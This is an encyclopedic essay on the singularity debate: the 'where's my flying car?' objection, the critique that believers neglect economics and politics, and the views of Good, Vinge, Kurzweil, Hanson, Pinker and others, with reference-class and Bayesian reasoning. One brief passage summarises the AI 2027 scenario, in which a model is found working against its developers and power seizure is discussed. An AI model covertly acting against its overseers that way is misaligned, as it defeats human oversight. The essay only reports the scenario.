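# The "Where Is My Flying Car?" Objection to the Singularity, and the Charge That Its Believers Ignore Society and Economics

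## What the singularity is, and how the flying car became an argument against it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually through machines smarter than people, changes the world faster or more deeply than people can foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public in 2005. Sceptics have often answered with a joke question, "Where's my flying car?" This flying car objection is that confident predictions of a transformed future have a poor record, and that this one deserves little more belief than the rest. Many sceptics also make the social context critique, which is that singularity writers treat technology as if it advances by itself and leave out politics, institutions, interests and costs.

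### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

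The name "singularity" is usually credited to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of publications, dates his first use of it in print to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge (1993) acknowledged in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the word was older. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

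Vinge named four ways to reach the singularity: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Beyond that point existing models of the world would stop working, which is why the term is borrowed from mathematics. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window still open in December 2026. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge did not want to give a date that could keep moving. He was therefore already responding to the complaint about failed forecasts in the singularity's best-known early text.

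Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shifted the emphasis from a machine to the pace of technological change. It defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil based this on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology as a whole advances exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

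### Three schools, and why an objection to one can miss the others

By 2007 people were conflating these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, separated them in a September post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The post (MIRI, 2007) lists three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, while people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

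The event horizon version of the singularity comes from Vinge. He argues that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on them will make the future fundamentally different. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level.

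Good and Yudkowsky represent the intelligence explosion view. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this view, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will look like. That contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which no such prediction is possible, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. Yudkowsky, who drew the distinction between core and strong claims,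 was an advocate of one of the schools, but the distinction is valid regardless.

Two reader comments on the technology site Slashdot, beneath a notice by jbcarr83 (2008), *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, target different arguments for the singularity. One reader argued that quantum tunnelling would soon prevent chipmakers from printing finer circuits. That weakens a forecast based on Moore's law, but it does much less to weaken Good's argument, which does not depend on a particular growth curve. Another reader argued that each generation of minds could be more intelligent than the last without intelligence growing indefinitely. If people built a mind twice as intelligent as themselves, and its successors were 2.5 times as intelligent as people, then 2.75 times, and so on, the series would never exceed three.

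If each gain in intelligence makes possible a further gain *k* times as large, a first gain of one unit leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … units in all. This sum is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below one and grows without limit when *k* is one or more. In the reader's example *k* is one half, so the first gain of one unit becomes two, and intelligence levels off at three times the human level. Yudkowsky's strong claim is in effect that *k* exceeds one. A reader may well doubt it, but neither the end of Moore's law nor the absence of flying cars shows what *k* is.

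Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. It concerns what people ought to want, whereas the singularity is a prediction. The two groups of believers overlap heavily, and Kurzweil belongs to both. The Extropians, a transhumanist group prominent in the 1990s, had their own definition of the singularity, as the moment when technology develops at its fastest. Two of Vinge's four routes to the singularity involve enhancing human beings. But a person can expect the singularity without fully welcoming it. Vinge considered human extinction a real possibility and admitted that he would sometimes rather view the singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty. A person can also hope for longer lives without expecting a runaway of any sort. Critics who treat transhumanists and singularity believers as one group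 are often right that the same people hold both views, but less often right to treat the arguments as the same.

### From *The Jetsons* to 140 characters

Nobody in particular promised flying cars. *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon about a family in 2062, aired an episode about buying one on October 7, 1962, and Smithsonian Magazine counts dozens of imagined flying cars before that. Inventors had also built a few that flew, including the one in Open Culture's *A Flying Car Took to the Skies Back in 1949* (2020). That article quotes the late anthropologist David Graeber, who described a promise "never quite articulated as a promise" and said that children from the fifties to the eighties picked up a set of assumptions about what adult life would be like. Much of this was entertainment, so anyone who counts the flying car as a failed forecast has to decide how much of it was a forecast.

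The joke grew out of retrofuturism, a later generation's half-fond, half-mocking interest in old pictures of the future. Latham (2009), in *Our Jaded Tomorrows*, picks out William Gibson's story "The Gernsback Continuum" (1981), whose narrator observes that after the war everyone did get a car, only without wings, and a Smithsonian exhibition of 1984 called "Yesterday's Tomorrows". Then the calendar caught up with the pictures. In an IBM commercial, quoted in *Items* (2005), the actor Avery Brooks complained: "It is the year 2000, but where are the flying cars?" Brooks added that he had been promised them. The commercial is a plausible source for the modern wording, though nobody seems to have proved it. A few years into the new century the question was already a headline, in Techdirt's *Where's My Flying Car?*

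Daniel H. Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, often gets credit for the jetpack version. His book *Where's My Jetpack?* came out in April 2007, but Latham found the same question in *Follies of Science*, a book by Eric and Jonathan Dregni from the year before. In *Dude, Where's My Jetpack?*, a magazine article from February 2007, Wilson (2007) also asked about flying cars, ray guns and X-ray specs. Latham thought the genre's mood had by then turned from nostalgia to recrimination. But Katherine Mangu-Ward, in Reason's *From Sky Flivver to Hydropolis*, replied to Wilson that such visions hide the innovations people did get, which had once seemed wild themselves.

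The most quoted version, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", is attributed to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. (Twitter then limited messages to 140 characters.) The line comes from the manifesto of Thiel's venture capital firm. His partner Bruce Gibney wrote the manifesto, according to *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters* (2013). It was circulating by July 23, 2011, when clay (2011) posted a link on the forum Hacker News and a commenter quoted the half about 140 characters. A *New Yorker* profile of Thiel helped attach the line to him, and The Philadelphia Inquirer titled its post about the profile *We wanted flying cars, and we got 140 characters*.

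Wilson and Thiel's firm were both impatient for the future, although it is mainly sceptics who use the phrase now. Wilson presented many of the missing inventions as fairly close. Founders Fund's manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, blames investors for backing trivial products. It concedes that many futurists of thirty years earlier would have been surprised by the lack of general AI, and calls AI underfunded and probably one of the most important and lucrative advances in history. Salon's *Back to the future* (2007), a review of Wilson's book, came close to turning this disappointment into an argument against the singularity. The reviewer moved from missing jetpacks to Kurzweil's singularity and called it basically the rapture with technology added, but didn't quite infer that the missing jetpacks were a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Steven Pinker drew that inference a year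 later. By July 2015, Hackett (2015) could describe the phrase as shorthand in *Flying cars exist*.

### The main rounds of the quarrel

- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, and reviewers take the argument to the general press.
- 2007 to 2011: Much of the dispute moves to blogs. Yudkowsky separates the three schools in 2007, partly out of annoyance at people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and dismissed it all as "geek religion". The economist Robin Hanson debates the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008. A sceptical columnist recalls another encounter from that year, an interview with Yudkowsky that went badly, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argues that the singularity is not near.
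- June 2008: *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, publishes a special report on the singularity. By jbcarr83's count most of its articles lean towards belief. Pinker's argument from failed futures appears there, and so does an essay by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, an early statement of the social context critique.
- After 2022: The release of ChatGPT that November revives the subject. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publishes an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025 and says in July 2026 that the singularity is under way. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, tells the International Monetary Fund that it began that year.

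Claims about 2045 have to rest on trends and track records. The latest round of the debate is about 2026, so anyone can check the claims against the economy and daily life, provided the two sides agree on what a singularity would look like to people living through it.

### Two charges that people take for one

Readers who commented under the Slashdot notice in 2008 made the two charges separately. One joked that in forty years people would be predicting the singularity for forty years later, which works as a joke without any explanation of why forecasts fail. Another ruled out a singularity because corporate interests, software patents and the like were stifling innovation, an objection that would apply even if nobody had ever made a forecast before.

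The two objections differ in method. The flying car objection uses the outside view, which means predicting a case from how often similar cases turned out a certain way, rather than from its details. It needs a reference class, the set of similar past cases, and an honest count of hits and misses. The social context critique is an inside-view argument about the causes of technological change. Its claim is that believers have left some of those causes out, so its evidence has to come from what singularity writers wrote and from the history of actual technologies.

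Wilson's catalogue of disappointments, as Salon's review retells it, includes technical, social and economic failures. The jetpack failed because blast-off produces dangerous heat. Laboratory-grown meat had stalled because consumers found it disgusting. The space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit, looked feasible but far too expensive. All three count equally as failed predictions, but only the meat and the elevator support the charge that believers ignore society and costs. If every failure had been like the jetpack, the record of futurists would be just as bad, but it would not support the social context critique.

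A writer can also ignore politics and still predict well, if political pressure happens to push in the same direction as the technology. Vinge expected it to, arguing that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a country which forbade it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. This account of politics is thin and may be wrong, but the failure of flying cars doesn't refute it.

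Wilson's book dealt only with gadgets, but Salon's reviewer minded much more that progress on gender, race and equality had stalled since the 1960s. The reviewer regretted the lack of social progress without claiming that society decides which technologies succeed, so this complaint differs from the social context critique, though the two are easy to confuse.

The two charges can work against each other. If a social critic shows that flying cars failed because of licensing, noise, liability and cost, a believer can ask whether those obstacles apply to software. The count of failed predictions is then somewhat weaker evidence against the singularity.

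## What singularity writers argued, and what they said about society and economics

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil published the main argument of *The Singularity Is Near* four years earlier, in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with the same feedback from each stage to the next. He also argued that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

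Kurzweil's best evidence concerns the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Steady exponential growth gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

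Moore's law covers only the last part of that curve. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors came before integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhausted its potential, and each time another took over. So the end of Moore's law would not have troubled Kurzweil, who expected it by 2019 at the latest, with three-dimensional circuits to follow.

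Kurzweil also gave a simple model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Then d*W*/d*t* = *cW* for some constant *c*, and both *V* and *W* grow exponentially. If spending on computing, *N*, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *cNW*, and the growth rate rises exponentially too.

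Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. If engineers instead needed computers four times as powerful to learn twice as fast, then with constant spending, d*W*/d*t* = *c*√*W*, and knowledge (*W*) would grow only as the square of time. Kurzweil supports his assumption mainly by pointing out that the resulting curve fits the twentieth-century data.

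He used the same curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain in about 2023. He estimated that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He added that hardware alone would not be enough, and that the most promising way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design.

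Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to all technology, but his measurements come mainly from computing, communications and DNA sequencing. His claim therefore covers flying cars, which are outside the fields he mainly measured. A believer could reply, perhaps correctly, that information technology is a special case, but then the law would not describe technology as a whole.

### The intelligence explosion in four premises

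In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls Good's argument the basic one for an intelligence explosion. Set out in steps, it has four premises:

1. Machines can match human intelligence.
2. Machines that match it can do AI research.
3. The gains from that research outrun the obstacles to further gains.
4. The result changes the world quickly.

Vinge noted in 1993 that much of the early controversy was about premise 1, that people could build a machine equal to a human. He thought that if they could, there was little doubt that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. The usual argument for the premise is that the brain is a physical system, so engineers who could not invent a mind might still copy one.

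Premise 2 follows almost directly, because AI research is work that people do. The ease of copying software also supports the premise. Kurzweil described spending years teaching one research computer to recognise speech, after which any other computer could download the trained patterns in seconds. Similarly, the first machine researcher could soon be copied thousands of times, if there was enough hardware to run the copies.

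Premise 3 is much less secure. More researchers, thinking faster, make each round of improvement larger. But problems get harder once the easy ones are gone, and some experiments take a fixed time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Hanson pressed this point on Yudkowsky in *Fund UberTool?* (2008), arguing that sets of tools often improve one another for a while but that these bursts usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

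Premise 4 concerns the world outside the laboratory. Someone could accept the first three premises and still expect factories, hospitals and legislatures to take decades to catch up.

None of the four premises requires technology in general to be accelerating. All four could be true even if aircraft, housing and medicine had not improved since 1970. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, his contribution to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, Hanson predicts a singularity in the form of a leap in economic growth. Yet he finds that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of innovation speeding up. Those figures are a problem for Kurzweil's argument but not for Good's.

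### The symposium of 1998

Believers were arguing about premise 4 among themselves well before the critics of 2008 did. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for participants to examine anything properly, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson had invited the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, but they were not among the thirteen.

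The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote "Singularity Meets Economy". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but saw no reason why it should jump straight to superintelligence, since people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He doubted even more that a superintelligence would change everything within weeks. To achieve anything, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and most of those would move at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades, for example, but clear gains in productivity had appeared only in the few years before he wrote, as companies reorganised their work around them. More predicted a surge instead of a singularity. He returned to the theme in 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", a post in *Extropic Thoughts*.

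Hanson argued in his own comment that if machines suddenly become smarter, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once, but output does not necessarily keep growing faster afterward. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' problems had become harder too. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, listed things that slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use): customers too poor to buy, factories that need time to retool, and the growing number of specialists that any large project requires.

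Vinge still expected a very fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He thought new technologies would soon be so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested enormous sums in the old ones, though the owners of the old equipment might regard this as a disaster. He gave no evidence for this prediction, whereas the record of business computing supported More. But Vinge did name signs to watch for, such as machines causing lasting unemployment and research organisations no longer running short of scientists. Yudkowsky's case that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable appealed to him strongly, but it also made him wary, because many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims.

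In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted Vinge's milder claim that a superhuman world would be harder to understand, but he made timing the central issue, and his own estimate was much later than Vinge's. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which human impatience limits investment, from a fast one, in which only the world's wealth limits it. From historical trends, he estimated that the fast mode was about a century and a half away, unless some new technology greatly raised the return on investment.

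### Hanson's growth modes

During the two weeks of discussion, Hanson also finished the first version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which used economic history to argue for another great acceleration. The paper models the last two million years as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with transitions between them. The table gives the estimates from his preferred model in the May 2000 version.

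| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant | Doublings of output it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because world output was actually doubling about every fifteen years. Hanson argued that industry had complemented farming, whereas farming had replaced foraging, so the latest transition was slow and still under way.

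Each mode in the table grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a further mode sped growth up by a similar factor, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within the next century, and called the estimate "remarkably precise". He presented all of this as conditional on another transition happening.

The precision depends on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together, which fitted the data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but put the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The abstract of another version of the paper describes a doubling time of days. In *IEEE Spectrum* he gave a week to a month, although dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by his factors of 60 to 250 gives roughly three weeks to three months.

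The data are also weak. The series has 54 points, and for most of history DeLong had inferred output from population estimates. In a later debate, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled the same history said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no better than verbal argument. Hanson's argument is nevertheless an outside view in favour of the singularity. His reference class is past changes in the rate of growth, whereas the flying car objection uses past predictions. His class contains only two well-documented transitions, and Yudkowsky, who shared his conclusion, distrusted this way of reaching it.

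Hanson also asked what could cause such a change. The cause would have to affect nearly everything, and he thought that even radical nanotechnology would not be enough, because it would only lower the cost of capital used in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy. Labour was different, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would therefore be enough, even if nobody ever made them smarter, so Hanson's argument does not need premise 3. Companies could build these machines faster than parents can raise children, the machines would cost less as computing got cheaper, and heavier use of computers would make computers improve faster. He thought the most likely such machine was a computer copy of a particular human brain.

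Hanson argued that machines raise the value of the jobs they cannot do and destroy wages in the jobs they can. So far the first effect had mostly been larger, but if machines could do every task, most people could no longer live on what they earned, while the owners of land and of machine businesses would become extremely rich. A ban on machine workers would create a huge black market unless governments enforced it harshly and everywhere. Hanson does consider governments, then, though a critic can fairly say he gives them too little weight. His draft for the magazine was more cautious than the published text. He told readers of his blog that he had written that such a break "may" come, but the printed version had him expecting it.

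### Politics, and a singularity that fails to arrive

The sociologist James Hughes wrote the best-known political book to come out of transhumanism, *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In it he argues for a democratic transhumanism, in which governments make sure that enhancement technologies are safe and available to everyone, and all persons have legal rights, human or not. This set him against the libertarians who had dominated the Extropian movement. In a 2007 talk on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Hughes said he wanted to build a bridge to mainstream public policy so that transhumanists could "come in from the cold, from the futurist fringes", which amounts to admitting that most of them were still on those fringes. He mainly asked who should get the technologies and under what rules, more than whether politics might keep them from arriving.

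Vinge considered what might stop the singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February talk, Vinge (2007) made his own version of the flying car joke about his prediction, imagining ageing nerds in old-folks' homes in 2040 asking plaintively where the singularity is.

Vinge's explanation of the failure is partly economic. In what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, programmers never learn to make good use of more powerful hardware. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can rescue them. Customers stop paying for faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would have allowed it to continue. In 1998 he had suggested, half in jest, an underlying rule that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If that were true, exponentially better hardware would bring only linear gains.

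Vinge then sketched three long-term futures. In "A Return to MADness", the Cold War's nuclear standoff returns, made worse by environmental stress. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, though he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

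Vinge also considered why spaceflight had not advanced as promised. Launching a kilogram into orbit had cost between $5,000 and $10,000 since about 1980, and he blamed public programmes that did not aim to make it cheaper. He proposed prizes, and guaranteed orders from governments or large companies for anyone who could meet a target price. He was explaining a disappointing technology in terms of institutions and incentives, which social critics say singularity writers never do.

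The accusation fits Kurzweil better. He did write about economics, and in his theory market competition drives technology forward. In an Edge interview, *The Singularity*, he said that most inventors fail because the market conditions for their product are not yet in place, even though the product works. He had begun studying trends to get his own timing right. But he mainly treated society as something that drives technology forward, and seldom considered that it might hold technology back. He wrote in 2001 that giving up technological advance would be economic suicide for people, companies and nations.

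The weakest part of the argument is the step from cheaper computing to a richer economy. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that the growth of the 1990s was no bubble. He said that recessions would be shallow and short, and that share prices should triple if investors understood exponential growth. He also expected the underlying rate of economic growth to keep doubling about every decade, from 3.5% a year in 2001 to about 14% by 2021. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, found in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) that between 2002 and 2024 American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil dropped the passage about 3.5% from later printings. He thanks many scientists and business people in his two main books on the singularity but, as far as FAI could tell, no economist.

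In 2024 Kurzweil answered that official figures miss most of the benefit because so many digital products are free. A phone costs a few hundred dollars and does things that no amount of money could buy in 1965. He has a point about how well off people are. But as FAI observes, his argument also implies that enormous technical progress can leave measured output, wages and tax revenue much as they were, which is far from the economy he described in 2001.

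### The case in late 2026

Believers now rely much less on long historical curves. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three views that many people working on AI and AI safety have come to share:

- Within a few years AI systems will probably do most of the work of building better AI systems, and this will greatly speed up AI progress.
- The process will quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the most capable people at virtually every mental task.
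- Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

Dan Williams, a philosopher, doubts the speed and scale of all this but accepts the direction. The argument is still Good's, but with a weaker first premise, since AI systems now have to match people only at AI research, not at everything, before the feedback begins. Williams can also cite measurements. According to an assessment published that November by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. This is direct evidence for the first view but much weaker evidence for the third, which concerns the economy outside AI companies.

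Present-day believers write about politics more than Kurzweil did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, is mostly about the challenges that would follow such an explosion, including a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, and the need for norms and laws suited to a changed world. Like Hughes's work, it deals mainly with what society should do about the technology.

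*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, gives politics a larger part. A fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. China steals one of its models. When researchers find signs that a later model is working against them, a committee of officials and executives has to choose between slowing down and racing on, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice. (By January 2026 the AI Futures Model, from the same group, put fully automated programming at 2031, according to FAI.)

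*AI 2027* also deals with the obstacles that More raised in 1998. To keep ahead of China, the American government sets up special economic zones where AI systems can direct the building of robot factories without the usual red tape. Vinge had also relied on rivalry between countries in 1993. In the scenario, a political decision can still slow the development of AI, but once superintelligence exists, regulation and construction time barely delay its spread.

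## The objection from failed predictions

### Pinker's argument from 2008 to 2026

Steven Pinker's short contribution to *IEEE Spectrum*'s June 2008 special report is probably the best-known statement of the flying car objection. Pinker argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence for it. He cited, among other examples, domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which futurists had pictured in detail and which never arrived. People can imagine 2045 in detail whether or not what they imagine is possible, so readers should not count a singularity writer's vivid description as evidence, even if it feels like knowledge.

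The website Edge then asked its contributors what would change everything. Pinker (2009), in *If You Insist*, answered that he had little faith in anyone's ability to predict that. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had suspended animation, a mission to Jupiter and a humanlike computer, none of which had arrived by 2001, but its characters used typewriters. Its American women were secretaries, receptionists and flight attendants, because few people in 1968 foresaw the feminism of the 1970s.

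Pinker also argued that such predictions fail because the effects of technologies depend on "billions of people's judgments of their costs and benefits" and on network effects that are very hard to foresee. An internet refrigerator may work perfectly and still fail to sell, because nobody wants to call a help line about a refrigerator. If he is right, forecasts of large social effects will often be wrong even when the engineers succeed. He added "But then again, maybe not" to his own prediction about personal genomics.

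Some of the predictions that Pinker listed as failures have since come true, at least in part. A restaurant in Singapore began serving meat grown from cells in 2020, and people now hold long conversations with computers. Cultured meat has not had sweeping effects, so Pinker's doubts about such effects have held up better than his list. A list of failed predictions shows only what has failed so far, and anyone who wants to turn it into a statistic has to give a date by which each forecast should have come true.

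Pinker later extended the objection from promises to warnings. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he wrote that the dark predictions of technological determinists are "repeatedly refuted by the course of events", citing 1984 and 2001 as reminders. Both are titles of fiction, so they are weak evidence about forecasting. His better example is from 1976, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on automatic speech recognition, saying its only conceivable application was government surveillance. Weizenbaum was an expert and meant the warning seriously, but people now use speech recognition to dictate messages.

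By 2026 Pinker was arguing mainly against predictions of extinction. In September the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses human bodies as raw material.

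Two months later Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, took up Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. He pointed out that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was about six weeks away. Holding a forecast to its date is a fair and effective use of the flying car objection. But the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario puts the extinction in mid-2030. The scenario's forecast for 2027 is the arrival of superintelligence, which cannot be tested yet because the year has not started.

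Pinker dismissed probabilities like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the exchange. He has a point, since nobody can derive a figure like 30% from a table of past cases. The same objection applies to a sceptic's 1%, unless the sceptic can derive it from such a table.

That autumn, other sceptics also appealed to the record of past predictions. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) responded to predictions that AI had a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. She called our record of predicting disruptive events and technologies "abysmal", and advised readers to ask who benefits when people believe a prediction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport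 (2026) described the idea that AI models will program better versions of themselves as a warmed-over trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, and linked to Good's paper.

Futurists' abysmal record counts against every confident forecast, including the forecast that little will change. The age of Good's idea shows that he was wrong about the date, which is some evidence against dates predicted since then but very little against the idea itself. Newport's more serious claim is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. This is an inside-view argument, so its strength doesn't depend on futurists' record.

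### A class with no successes

Pinker, Véliz and Newport don't define the set of past cases they have in mind. Around 2010, a user called taw defined such a set on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Taw argued that the outside view nearly always gives forecasts at least as good as the inside view's. According to taw, beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge reference class, and none has come true. Taw said that beliefs in almost omnipotent beings have the same record, and that predictions relying on technology nobody is close to having do only slightly better. Taw gave the singularity a very low probability because it fits all three descriptions. Many of the forum's users thought it likely, and taw challenged them to find a convincing reference class in which such predictions come true.

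Taw's argument is harder to answer than Pinker's list. A believer can answer the list by saying that AI is nothing like a jetpack. But taw compared singularity writers with other people who announced that history was about to change completely, and many of them also had detailed reasons why their own case was different.

Taw gave no number, but one can be calculated with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule assumes that every prediction in the class has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that at the outset every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next prediction comes true is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes, this is 1/(*n* + 2). Each failure makes small values of *p* more plausible relative to large ones, because *n* failures in a row have probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average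 of *p* weighted by that probability is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5%, after 20 failures and 1/102, or about 1%, after 100.

However long the run of failures, the rule never gives the next prediction a zero chance of coming true. After *n* failures, the chance that the next *m* predictions also fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a hundred failures, the chance that the next hundred predictions all fail is 101/201, so there is almost an even chance that at least one comes true. A person can reasonably doubt each new prediction and still think that one may eventually be right.

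The result also depends on what counts as a success. One success in twenty cases would double the estimate from 1/22 to 2/22, or about 9%. Several commenters on taw's post counted the Industrial Revolution as a success because it did bring a new world, and one argued that many of the industrialists understood this at the time. Another pointed out that a correct prediction of human extinction could never be recorded as a success, because nobody would be left to record it. The size of the class is also uncertain, because some predictions share a source. If a hundred preachers all took their date from the same book of prophecy, their failures should count as something closer to one case than to a hundred.

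### How evidence moves a low starting point

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a starting probability with evidence about the particular case. Suppose the starting probability is 1%, and someone finds evidence that is 50 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Among 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If the evidence appears for half of the true claims, it appears for 1% of the false ones, which gives 50 true claims and 99 false ones. Of those 149 claims, 50 are true, or about 34%. If the starting probability were 4.5%, the same evidence would raise it to about 70%.

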